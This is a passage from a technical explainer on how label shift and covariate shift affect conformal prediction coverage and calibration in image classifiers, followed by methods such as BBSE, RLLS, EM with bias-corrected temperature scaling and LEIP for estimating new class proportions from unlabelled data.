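The two effects can also offset each other. If the new camera goes to the site with 90% deer, coverage is 86.0%. The easier mix adds 5.8 points and the poorer images subtract 10.1, so the easier mix masks more than half of the loss from the poorer images.

Under label shift, the differences q(y) − p(y) always add up to zero, so some classes must shrink when others grow, and part of the effect on coverage usually cancels. The changes c′(y) − c(y) under covariate shift need not cancel. Blur and noise remove details that distinguish the classes, so the probability of the true class tends to fall and its score tends to rise. More images of every class then score above a threshold that suited sharp images. These losses add up, so coverage can fall below that of the worst source class, which cannot happen under label shift.

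In Sharma and Dutta's tests on ImageNet photographs, average coverage fell for all three families of models as noise, compression and blur became more severe. But not every change in appearance lowers coverage for every class.

When images are corrupted, a classifier may assign many of them to the same class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports such a case for CIFAR-10 with added noise. Average accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 41.6%, but accuracy stayed high for one class because the network assigned many images of the other classes to it. The paper measures accuracy, not coverage, but a class that receives high probabilities on noisy images will also be in most of their prediction sets, so its coverage should stay about the same or even rise.

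The effect on coverage also depends on the nonconformity score. Suppose an image is so blurred that a classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%. If the score is one minus the probability and the threshold is 0.85, no class qualifies and the set is empty. APS, another common score, adds up the probabilities from the most probable class down to the class in question. With ties broken at random and an APS threshold of 0.95, nine of the ten classes qualify, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the true class even if the probabilities carry no information about the image. APS can therefore preserve coverage by returning larger sets. Sharma and Dutta found that CLIP, whose probabilities are relatively flat, covered more than the target share of blurred food photographs, while coverage for the related model OpenCLIP fell to 81%.

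A shift in style can change which classes are hard without making all of them harder. When Sharma and Dutta moved from ImageNet photographs to sketches of the same 1,000 classes, average coverage with APS fell only from 90% to about 86%, but coverage of the worst class was almost zero. They also computed the threshold each class would need for 90% coverage. For CLIP, only about 55% of the classes needed a higher threshold on sketches than on photographs. CLIP's accuracy for a class on photographs was weakly correlated with the coverage of that class on sketches (rank correlation 0.14).

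The target images may also be easier than the source images. Han and colleagues set a threshold on clip-art pictures of household and office objects and applied it to photographs. Average coverage was 98%, above the 90% target, but coverage for the worst class was 19%.

### Coverage for every image and for every class

The formula for covariate shift is similar, but it averages over images instead of classes. Let a(x) be the probability that the set for image x contains the true class, the sum of p(y|x) over the classes in the set. Covariate shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so a(x) is unchanged too. Coverage on the target is the average of a(x) over q(x). It differs from coverage on the source by at most the total variation distance between p(x) and q(x), times the gap between the highest and lowest a(x).

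In the earlier example with clear and ambiguous X-rays, a(x) was 99% or 60%, and 60% of the images changed from clear to ambiguous. The limit is therefore 0.6 × (99 − 60) = 23.4 points, which equals the fall in coverage from 91.2% to 67.8%. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute such losses to the threshold, which is too low for the target if images with low scores are over-represented in the calibration set.

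Prediction sets that reach the promised coverage for every image keep it under any covariate shift, and sets that reach it for every class keep it under any label shift. Sets can have either kind of coverage without the other.

Podkopaev and Ramdas built the prediction sets in the three-cloud simulation from the true class probabilities, using a randomised version of APS, so the sets had almost exactly the promised coverage at every source point. They would have kept that coverage under any covariate shift, but they lost it under label shift because label shift changes the probability of each class at a given point.

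For the reverse case, suppose the clear and ambiguous X-rays are distributed symmetrically between two equally common classes. Both classes then have 91% coverage on the source data, so coverage stays at 91% if only the class proportions change. When ambiguous images become more common, coverage drops to 68% in both classes, even though the classes are still equally common.

Coverage for every class and coverage for every image are both harder to obtain than average coverage. Coverage for every class is possible with a separate threshold for each class, but the sets will be very large unless each class has many calibration images. A calibration set might contain hundreds of photographs of foxes but will hardly ever contain the same photograph twice, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage for every image is impossible to guarantee in general.

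*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method in which the user chooses a family of weight functions that may depend on the image, the class or both. The method gives approximately the target coverage for every shift whose density ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) belongs to that family. A family with one free weight per class includes all label shifts. Adding a few image features, such as brightness or time of day, would include some covariate shifts as well. A larger family needs a larger calibration set, because the possible error grows with the size of the family.

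When a change in appearance alters both q(x|y) and q(y|x), per-class coverage can fail because foxes, for example, no longer look the same, and per-image coverage can fail because the same image no longer has the same class probabilities. The guarantee in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* holds under such a change only if the density ratio of the shift belongs to the family chosen in advance.

### Which shift is harder to notice

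Whether label shift is harder to notice than covariate shift depends on what a classifier's users monitor. It seems subtler because each image looks normal.

| Monitored quantity | Label shift | Appearance change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and coverage within each class | Unchanged | Usually lower, often unevenly |
| Image features | Change only through the mix | Often change clearly |
| Classifier outputs | Change through the mix | May change little, or as if the mix had changed |
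| Average coverage | Changes by at most d times the spread | Can fall much further, or stay the same |

Checking each class separately does not reveal label shift. If a hospital collects 200 new X-rays with pneumonia and 200 without, it will find the same accuracy and coverage in each group as before the shift. Looking at the images or measuring their sharpness does not reveal the shift either.

The average size of the prediction sets is easy to monitor because it needs no labels, but it is a poor guide to label shift. Like coverage, it is a weighted average over classes. If photographs of deer and foxes get sets of the same average size, the overall average is the same at every site, while coverage ranges from 78.7% to 96.1%. Changes in appearance often have a large effect on set size. When Sharma and Dutta switched from photographs to sketches, the average size of CLIP's sets grew from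 11.5 classes to 26.7, although average coverage fell by only about four points.

The classifier's own probabilities can even be falsely reassuring. In the earlier example, pneumonia rises from 10% to 30% of patients, and 80% of cases show an opacity. With a coverage target of 95%, a classifier that is exact on the source assigns the set {pneumonia, no pneumonia} to X-rays with an opacity and {no pneumonia} to the rest. Source coverage is 98%, above the 95% target because many images share the same score.

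A hospital without new labels might estimate coverage by adding the model's probabilities for the classes in each set and averaging over the images. After the shift, this estimate rises slightly, from 98.0% to 98.3%, because more X-rays have an opacity and therefore get the full set. Actual coverage falls to 94.0%, because the 20% of pneumonia patients without an opacity are now 6% of all patients, and their sets omit pneumonia. Counting the predicted classes does not reveal the change, because the most probable class is still "no pneumonia" for every X-ray. If covariate shift had caused the same increase in opacities, the estimate of 98.3% would have been correct.

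Comparing the full distribution of outputs would reveal this label shift, since the share of X-rays that get the higher probability of pneumonia nearly doubles. Monitoring outputs often detects label shift more easily than covariate shift. In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, the output tests that worked best for changes in prevalence detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of female patients on chest X-rays. A shift that doesn't change the outputs doesn't change the prediction sets either, so it affects coverage only if the true classes behind those outputs have changed, which a hospital that monitors only outputs would not learn.

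The order can also be reversed for users who have labels but look only at average coverage. In the deer and fox example, a label shift lowers the average by 11.6 points although coverage within each class is unchanged. A change in appearance can instead leave the average steady while coverage of one class is very low. When Sharma and Dutta blurred their car photographs in five steps, average coverage stayed at about 91% until the harshest step, while coverage of the worst class was between 9% and 20% at every step. Checking each class would have revealed the problem even before any blur, when the worst class had 18% coverage, but checking only the average would have missed it until the last step.

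## Coverage and calibration losses measured on images

Correia and Louizos measured the coverage of uncorrected prediction sets on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. They used a ResNet-50 network and scored each class as one minus its predicted probability. In each of ten runs, they set a threshold for 90% coverage on 300 clean photographs and applied it to 30,000 other photographs, all corrupted. The figures below are averages over all 15 corruptions.

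| Severity | Coverage | Coverage with added label shift | Average set size | Set size needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 79.2% | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 58.7% | 59.2% | 3.3 | 80.1 |
| 5 | 29.8% | 29.8% | 3.3 | 338.6 |

The last column uses thresholds fitted to labelled images with the same corruption. At severity 5, sets that reach 90% coverage contain an average of 339 of the 1,000 classes, but the uncorrected sets contain only 3.3. The uncorrected sets stay small because the old threshold includes only classes above a fixed probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A user monitoring average set size would have had little warning, although CLIP's average set size more than doubled between photographs and sketches.

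Coverage varied widely among the corruptions included in the averages. At severity 5, it was 78.0% for brightened images but 6.5% for images with impulse noise (scattered bright and dark specks). Even at severity 1, impulse noise lowered coverage to 68.2%, more than brightening did at severity 5.

Much subtler changes can also break the guarantee. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, tested ResNets and two families of vision transformers on several altered versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by closely following the original procedure. Coverage fell below the 90% target for every model on every altered dataset, though the larger transformers lost the least coverage. In a separate test with a 99% target, a ResNet-50 reached 97% on ImageNet-V2, so the share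 of prediction sets missing the true class was about 3% instead of the intended 1%.

### Why added label shift left the average unchanged

To simulate label shift, Correia and Louizos drew new class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions, and resampled the corrupted images to match. They centred the distribution on the original proportions, so each class keeps its original share on average over many draws. Coverage is the sum of the class coverages weighted by these shares, so its expected value also stays the same, however much coverage differs between classes. The two coverage columns agree closely because of this design, so their agreement is not evidence that label shift is harmless.

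The individual draws were extreme because the Dirichlet parameter for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 0.01, ten times the class's original share. In a typical draw, about 40 classes receive 99% of the images, and the distance d between the old and new proportions averages about 0.95 out of a possible 1. Coverage in any one draw therefore depends heavily on whether those 40 classes are easy or hard.

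The variation between runs reflects this. Correia and Louizos give each coverage with a ± figure, which in their other tables is the standard deviation over the ten runs. For averages over all 15 corruptions, this figure also includes the differences between corruptions, which account for nearly all of the ±18.9 points at severity 5. The effect of label shift is easier to see in the results for single corruptions, given here at severity 1.

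| Corruption | Without label shift | With label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 88.5 ± 1.8 | 89.5 ± 2.4 |
| JPEG compression | 83.4 ± 2.6 | 83.3 ± 5.5 |
| Contrast | 82.6 ± 2.9 | 82.9 ± 8.0 |
| Snow | 73.2 ± 3.3 | 72.5 ± 9.5 |

Over all 15 corruptions at this severity, the typical standard deviation rises from about 3 points to nearly 7. Part of the increase is sampling noise, because the resampling left only about 300 test images. At 80% coverage, a sample of that size adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which would raise the total from about 3 points to about 4. The class mix probably accounts for the rest and would contribute about 5 points by itself. Since this Dirichlet distribution divides the standard deviation of the class coverages by √11, the class coverages would then have a standard deviation of roughly 17 points. These estimates are rough because there were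 only ten runs per corruption.

Each user has only one deployment, so average coverage over ten deployments can misrepresent the coverage a user gets. In the snow example, coverage is 63% in a deployment one standard deviation below the mean and 82% in a deployment one standard deviation above it. The mean, 72.5%, is almost the same as coverage without label shift.

The second dataset, iWildCam, had 182 classes. Correia and Louizos trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from some cameras, set the threshold on 300 photographs from others and tested it on a third group. Coverage was 79.6% (±3.1) without added label shift and 82.5% (±8.2) with it. The first figure probably includes some label shift, since cameras at different sites photograph different mixes of species. The rise of 2.9 points is about as large as its standard error over ten runs, so it doesn't show that label shift raised coverage.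 The larger spread matters more to a user, because if coverage is roughly normally distributed, about one deployment in six would have coverage above 91% and another one in six below 74%.

### Label shifts that lower the average

Random draws favour easy and hard classes equally often, but a real label shift may consistently favour the hard ones. Kasa and Taylor measured such a case on PlantNet-300K, a set of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. They set thresholds for 90% coverage on photographs with these uneven proportions, then calculated both the ordinary average coverage and an average that weights every species equally. The second average is the coverage the same sets would have after a pure label shift to equal proportions.

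| Network | Score | Coverage, original proportions | Coverage, equal proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | One minus probability | 89.9% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-152 | APS | 90.0% | 64.8% |
| DeiT-B | One minus probability | 89.8% | 54.1% |
| DeiT-B | APS | 90.0% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B | One minus probability | 89.9% | 46.1% |
| ViT-B | APS | 89.9% | 74.4% |

DeiT-B and ViT-B are vision transformers. For ViT-B with the simpler score, the change in proportions alone lowers coverage by 44 points, because the rare species have much lower coverage than the common ones. APS reduces this loss but enlarges ViT-B's sets, which contain 12.4 species on average instead of 1.6, and 98 when every species counts equally. Between 43% and 74% of the species had less than 90% coverage, depending on the network and score. That share is less reliable than the averages, since a species with a single test photograph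 can only have a measured coverage of 0% or 100%.

Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2025) created a label shift with three CIFAR-10 classes in *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification*. Their 2,000 calibration images were 10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs. Each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs, so d was 0.6. Over 1,000 repetitions, methods that pooled the calibration images of all classes could miss the nominal coverage by a wide margin, while versions that calibrated each class separately maintained it. The images within each class came from the same pool before and after the shift, so the changed proportions explain the loss of coverage.

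Their coverage figures are for whole batches, and a batch counts as covered only if the prediction set includes the correct combination of all five labels. A small loss of coverage per image therefore causes a larger loss for the batch. The simplest of their methods aims for 98% coverage per image to reach 90% for the batch. If coverage per image fell to 95%, and errors on different images were independent, batch coverage would fall to 77%. Batch results therefore can't be compared with the single-image figures from ImageNet-C or PlantNet.

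*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested APS on HAM10K, a collection of skin lesions in seven classes, and on the lymph-node images of Camelyon17. On skin images from the same source, average coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target only for nevi (common moles) and below it for the other six classes, including melanoma. A clinic that sees more melanomas and fewer nevi would therefore get lower average coverage from the same prediction sets.

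For Camelyon17, Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on slides from three clinics and used slides from two others as the target. Coverage fell below the nominal level at the new clinics, and also on the original clinics' images when the team resampled them to change the proportions of the two classes. The networks had classified 97.6% of the original clinics' images correctly, but high average accuracy does not rule out a large loss of coverage. If average coverage is 98%, a class that makes up half the source data must have at least 96% coverage, but one that makes up 5% could have as little as 60%.

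Label shift can also push coverage above the target. Corbetta, Finos and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints*, used gene activity instead of images to sort mouse gut cells into 15 types. With a 90% target, one change in the proportions of cell types lowered coverage to 86.4% on average over 100 random splits. Another change, from a balanced calibration set to an unbalanced test set, raised it to 93.4%. The excess coverage made the prediction sets less informative, with the largest containing nine cell types, compared with five after a correction for the shift.

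### Comparing the two kinds of shift

These results don't show that changed appearance is generally more harmful than changed class proportions, because no severity level corresponds to a d of 0.4. Severity 5 is the strongest setting chosen for each corruption in ImageNet-C, whereas d is the share of images that moves from shrinking to growing classes. Severity isn't even comparable across corruptions, as the results for brightness and impulse noise show.

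The total variation distance between the joint distributions of images and labels applies to both kinds of shift, but it does not determine how much coverage is lost. If a detector can always tell corrupted images from clean ones, the distance is 1, whether the corruption lowers coverage by a few percentage points or by more than 80.

A fair comparison changes one thing at a time. Correia and Louizos's results for one corruption at different severities meet this condition, as do Kasa and Taylor's two averages for each network and score, which use the same class coverages. Comparing results with and without label shift at one severity is also fair if it includes the spread and allows for the smaller test sets. But the 46% for ViT-B on PlantNet and the 59% for ResNet-50 at severity 3 come from different networks, classes and photographs, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

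A hospital can still compare the shifts it expects. With one classifier and one threshold, it could measure the coverage lost, in percentage points, to a typical winter rise in pneumonia and to a planned change of scanner. It would not need a common scale for the shifts themselves.

### Calibration error under changed appearance

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early reference on calibration under corruption. It reports tests of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, with 16 types of distortion at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew stronger. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images kept the expected calibration error low under weak distortions. The error rose significantly under stronger ones but was still lower than without scaling.

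Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks worked best under strong distortions, and five networks provided most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or strong distortions, so greater capacity did not explain the benefit.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) report more recent measurements in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, using three digit datasets: MNIST and USPS, which are handwritten, and SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. In each test, they trained networks on two datasets and measured top-label calibration error on the third. The table gives this error in percent, averaged over ten runs, before and after temperature scaling.

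| Target | LeNet-5 | LeNet-5, scaled | DenseNet-40 | DenseNet-40, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3 | 27.7 | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| USPS | 22.9 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 13.1 |
| SVHN | 61.9 | 61.3 | 80.8 | 77.2 |

Temperature scaling made little difference, especially for LeNet-5. The calibration errors on house numbers also imply very poor accuracy. A consistently overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, so if DenseNet-40 was overconfident throughout, it classified at most about 19% of the house-number digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. These networks are much smaller than current vision models, and a new style of digit is a different change from blur or noise, so the figures don't indicate how well a large current model stays calibrated on corrupted photographs.

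Dong and colleagues also prove that a strict covariate shift leaves calibration unchanged exactly when, among images with the same predicted probabilities, the average true probability of each class is the same in the source and the target. In their example, images vary along a single feature, centred at −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The model's output and the true probability both depend only on the distance from zero. Images at −1 and 1 therefore receive the same prediction and have the same true class probabilities, so the calibration error at each predicted probability does not change.

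## Estimating new class proportions from unlabelled images

Correcting for label shift requires the class weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y). Counting labels gives the source proportions, but the target images usually have no labels to count. Under label shift, a classifier's outputs can take their place, because their distribution within each class stays the same. If f(x) is the output for image x, then

q(f(x) = z) = Σ_y q(y) p(f(x) = z | y).

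The target outputs are therefore a mixture of per-class outputs. Labelled source images show what each class's outputs look like, so only the mixture proportions are unknown.

Working with outputs also avoids the much harder task of modelling the images themselves. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) compared their output-based method with kernel mean matching, which uses the inputs directly. They could not run the kernel method on more than about 8,000 images because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the sample size.

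### Black-box shift estimation

The method of Lipton and colleagues, black-box shift estimation or BBSE, uses only the predicted class ŷ of each image. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the share of source images that have true class j and predicted class i. Since p(ŷ = i | y = j) is the same on the target,

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j) = Σ_j C_ij w(j).

In matrix form this is Cw = q, where q here is the vector of predicted class shares on the target. Labelled source images give C, unlabelled target images give q, and solving for w gives the weights.

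Suppose a classifier correctly recognises 90% of the images in each of two classes (90% recall), and the classes are equally common in the source data. The confusion matrix is then as follows.

| | Truly class 1 | Truly class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Predicted class 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the classifier assigns 66% of target images to class 1, the equations are

0.45 w(1) + 0.05 w(0) = 0.66
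0.05 w(1) + 0.45 w(0) = 0.34.

Adding the two equations shows that the weights sum to 2, and subtracting them shows that the weights differ by 0.8. The weights are therefore 1.4 and 0.6, and class 1 makes up 70% of the target. Counting predictions gives 66%, because the classifier labels 7% of the target as class 0 when it is class 1, and 3% as class 1 when it is class 0.

With two classes, the same calculation can be written as (0.66 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.70. This formula is a standard way to correct a disease survey for an imperfect test. Epidemiologists published a forerunner of Lipton and colleagues' estimator in 1966.

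BBSE doesn't need calibrated probabilities or even an accurate classifier. If the classifier in the example swapped its two labels, it would be wrong on 90% of source images, but the equations would still give 70%. The method fails when the classifier's predictions don't depend on the true class, for example if it always predicts the same class.

### Noise and nearly singular matrices

A weak classifier has a nearly singular confusion matrix, so very different weights produce almost the same predicted shares. With recall r in both classes, the estimated share of class 1 is (predicted share − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1), so any error in the predicted share is also divided by 2r − 1. The table shows the effect for 1,000 target images when the true share is 70% and the confusion matrix is known exactly.

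| Recall | Expected share predicted as class 1 | Standard error of predicted share | Standard error of estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 70% | 58% | 1.6 points | 3.9 points |
| 55% | 52% | 1.6 points | 16 points |

In practice, errors in the confusion matrix add to this. Lipton and colleagues prove that the squared error of the weights has an upper bound proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of C. In the example, σ is 0.4 at 90% recall and 0.05 at 55%. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only the share of the rarest source class, which is 0.01 with 100 balanced classes. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a balanced source set where possible and suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ, which a developer can calculate from labelled source data alone.

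Sampling noise can make a weight negative. If the target contains no images of class 1, the classifier with 90% recall should assign 10% of images to that class. If it assigns only 8% in a particular sample, the estimated share of class 1 is −2.5%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero.

The matrix may also have no inverse, for instance when a class is so rare in the source that the classifier never predicts it. One remedy is a "soft" confusion matrix, which averages the predicted probabilities instead of counting the top class. Another is to merge the classes that the classifier can't separate, though this gives only their combined share. Even a usable estimate may be far off in a small sample, so *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) computes confidence regions for the weights.

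### Regularised estimation

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, limit the damage from noise by favouring small shifts. Their method, RLLS, estimates θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class if nothing has changed. It chooses the θ that minimises

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where b is the change in the predicted shares from source to target and Δ reflects the likely error in C. The final weights are 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1.

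In the two-class example, the predicted shares change by 0.16 and −0.16, and the solution without a penalty is θ = (0.4, −0.4). With a symmetric matrix like this one, RLLS returns the full estimate if Δ is below 0.4, the smallest singular value, and an estimate of no shift if Δ is above it. For the classifier with 55% recall, the cutoff is 0.05. Penalising the squared length of θ would shrink every estimate, and Azizzadenesheli and colleagues avoid this because it could badly understate large shifts. Setting the factor λ to 0.5 gives a partial correction, with weights of 1.2 and 0.8 and an estimated share of 60%.

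"Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts" gives an error bound that is smaller than BBSE's by a factor equal to the number of classes and doesn't require a minimum sample size. The theoretical value of Δ, which sets the regularization strength, was too cautious in practice, and one hundredth of it gave better estimates.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also tested how strongly to apply the weights when retraining a classifier on 1,000 source images of handwritten digits. Five of the ten digits each made up only 1% of these images. With very few target images, ignoring the weights gave the highest accuracy. A partial correction was best with 10 to 500 target images, and the full correction was best with more than 1,000. The full correction needed more target images when the classifier used to estimate the confusion matrix was worse. They caution that training without weights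 sometimes beat both RLLS and BBSE.

### Maximum likelihood

The method that Saerens and colleagues introduced in 2002 uses the predicted probabilities instead of the predicted classes. It is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two calculations:

1. Start with the source proportions as the estimate of the target proportions.
2. Correct the probabilities of every target image with the current weights, using the formula for label shift.
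3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target images. The averages are the new estimate of the proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the classifier in the two-class example gives class 1 a probability of 90% whenever it predicts class 1 and 10% otherwise. In the first round both weights are 1, so the probabilities don't change and their average is 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 62.8%. The weights for the second round are therefore 1.256 and 0.744. They raise 90% to 93.8% and 10% to 15.8%, and the new average is 67.3%. The next two rounds give 68.9% and 69.6%, and the estimate converges to 70%.

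The algorithm finds the weights that maximise the likelihood of the target outputs, or equivalently the sum over target images of log Σ_y w(y) f_y(x). *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that this function is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

EM and BBSE agree in this example because the classifier has only two possible outputs, which contain no more information than the predicted class. Real classifiers output many probabilities. A 99% deer rating is stronger evidence of a deer than a 55% rating, but both count equally in a confusion matrix of predicted classes.

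Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, tested whether this loss of detail explains why EM often does better. They ran the maximum-likelihood method on probabilities taken from the confusion matrix, so every image with the same predicted class had the same output. Its error rose to roughly that of BBSE. In a simulation, they also grouped the exact probabilities into bins, and the error fell as they used more bins. EM's advantage therefore comes from the finer outputs rather than from maximising the likelihood.

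### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

BBSE measures how the classifier behaves on each class, whereas EM relies on the classifier's own probabilities. Garg and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two Gaussian distributions of variance 1, centred at μ for class 0 and −μ for class 1. The classes are equally common in the source, while class 0 makes up a fraction α of the target. The classifier uses only the sign of x, giving class 0 probability c if x ≥ 0 and 1 − c otherwise.

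Let r be the share of class 0 points with x ≥ 0. The classifier is calibrated only if c = r. Even with unlimited target data, the errors in the two weights add up to

4 · |(1 − 2α)(r − c)/(1 − 2c)|.

The error is proportional to both the size of the shift and the miscalibration. With r = 0.9 and α = 0.7, the numbers match the two-class example, except that class 0 is now the common class.

| Probability c given to class 0 when x ≥ 0 | Share of class 0 estimated by EM |
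|---|---|
| 95% | 67.8% |
| 90% (calibrated) | 70.0% |
| 80% | 76.7% |
| 70% | 90.0% |

In each case, 66% of target points have x ≥ 0. If the classifier's stated probability of 70% were correct and class 0 made up 70% of the target, only 58% of points would fall there, so EM estimates a larger share for class 0 to match the observed 66%. BBSE estimates 70% in every row because the predicted classes, and therefore the confusion matrix, are the same.

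Underconfidence harms these estimates more than overconfidence does. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports the same tendency in a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, although EM still came much closer to the true proportions than no correction did.

With more than two classes, EM can converge to the wrong weights even if the classifier is class-wise calibrated. Garg and colleagues constructed a three-class model that is class-wise but not canonically calibrated. When the true target shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the EM weights correspond to shares of about 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%. If the classifier is canonically calibrated and the classes produce sufficiently different outputs, EM converges to the right weights as the target sample grows.

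### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

Calibration for EM has to remove systematic bias, which is a difference between the average predicted probability of a class and its actual share. Suppose the two-class model overstates the odds of class 1 by a factor of two, so that a probability of 90% becomes 94.7% and 10% becomes 18.2%. EM then converges to a share of 61% for class 1, even if the target is identical to the balanced source.

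As with label shift itself, a single temperature can't undo this error. Bias-corrected temperature scaling, or BCTS, therefore fits a constant b_k for each class as well as the temperature T:

new probability of class k ∝ exp(log f_k(x)/T + b_k).

In the example, constants that halve the odds of class 1 restore the original 90% and 10%. With ten classes, the method has 11 parameters, all fitted on the labelled calibration images. Alexandari and colleagues also tested vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier for each class instead of a single temperature. On CIFAR-10, both methods left much less systematic bias than temperature scaling alone.

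*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) also examines this kind of bias by adding a constant to the log-odds of a two-class model. Several methods of estimating prevalence became less accurate as the constant grew.

As a further safeguard, Alexandari and colleagues propose defining the source proportions in EM as the model's average probabilities on source images instead of the label frequencies. In the biased example, the average for class 1 is 56.5%. If the target is the same as the source, EM starts at 56.5% and stays there, which gives the correct weights of 1.

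Evidence on this choice is mixed. Alexandari and colleagues found that using label frequencies could make EM harmful without bias correction. However, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, got better results with label frequencies for uncalibrated models. With BCTS the choice should matter little, because fitting its constants by maximum likelihood makes the average predicted probabilities match the label frequencies on the calibration set.

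### How the methods compare

Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic damage from 0 (healthy) to 4. For the CIFAR tests, they drew the new class proportions from Dirichlet distributions, with a parameter of 0.1 for the extreme shifts and 10 for the mild one. In the retinal test, the healthy share fell from 73% to 50%. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights, as the median over 100 runs. BBSE and RLLS used soft confusion matrices. The last row gives the approximate error from assuming that the class proportions have not changed, calculated from the design of each shift.

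| Method | CIFAR-10, extreme shift | CIFAR-100, extreme shift | CIFAR-100, mild shift | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled source images | 8,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| EM, no calibration | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.363 | 0.35 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 0.139 | 0.47 |
| EM, BCTS | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.40 |
| BBSE, BCTS | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 0.097 | 1.40 |
| RLLS, BCTS | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.073 | 0.87 |
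| All weights set to 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

On CIFAR-10, BCTS reduced EM's error by a factor of 36, while temperature scaling alone barely helped. RLLS had about the same error with and without calibration, so it is the safer choice for an uncalibrated model. After BCTS, EM was more accurate than RLLS and BBSE in most tests.

With 100 classes and a mild shift, no method did much better than leaving the weights at 1. Each class had only about 100 labelled images, and the errors in the estimated weights were almost as large as the shift itself. RLLS did best with 10,000 labelled images. With 7,000, its error was 0.109, slightly higher than with no correction, while EM with BCTS had an error of 0.092.

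EM gained little from the larger samples. Garg and colleagues split its error into two parts, which likely explains why. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of unlabelled target images, but the error from miscalibration remains no matter how many are added. More labelled source images can reduce the miscalibration, but the form of the correction limits how much.

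With only 500 labelled retinal images, BBSE and RLLS gave worse weights than no correction. About 135 of those images showed disease, spread over four grades. With 1,500 labelled images, the errors of BBSE, RLLS and EM with BCTS fell to 0.46, 0.42 and 0.19, all below the 0.60 for no correction. BCTS did not help EM in the smallest sample, but when the healthy share rose to 90% instead, it reduced EM's error from 0.090 to 0.023.

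Better weights don't always improve accuracy by much. On CIFAR-10, correcting the probabilities with the weights from EM and BCTS raised accuracy by nearly six percentage points under the extreme shift but by less than one under the mild shift. Zhang and colleagues found only a slight gain under extreme shift, and the average recall over classes fell markedly. They conclude that current adaptation methods are not consistently effective. Some loss of average recall is expected, however, because a classifier corrected for the target class proportions predicts the rare classes less often.

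### Incremental updates and changing proportions

Zhang and colleagues replace the repeated averaging of EM with a running count of predicted classes. Their method, LEIP, works as follows:

1. Rank the target images by the probability of their most probable class, and accept the predictions for the most confident ones. The share accepted equals the lowest recall of any class on the source.
2. Take the remaining images in order of confidence. Correct each one's probabilities using the class proportions counted so far, and add its most probable class to the count.
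3. Correct all the images with the final proportions, and count the most probable classes once more.

Suppose the source data were balanced and the first step accepts 600 deer and 250 foxes from a camera. If the classifier gives the next image a 45% probability of deer and 55% of fox, the correction raises the deer probability to 66%, so the image is classified as a deer.

LEIP needs the right class to come first after the correction but doesn't need every probability to be exact. In tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it had a lower error than EM and RLLS in every setting that used BCTS or vector scaling. For a moderate shift on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and BCTS, the mean squared errors were 0.00068 for LEIP, 0.00083 for RLLS and 0.00087 for EM. Without calibration, RLLS did better than both LEIP and EM on CIFAR-10 in most settings.

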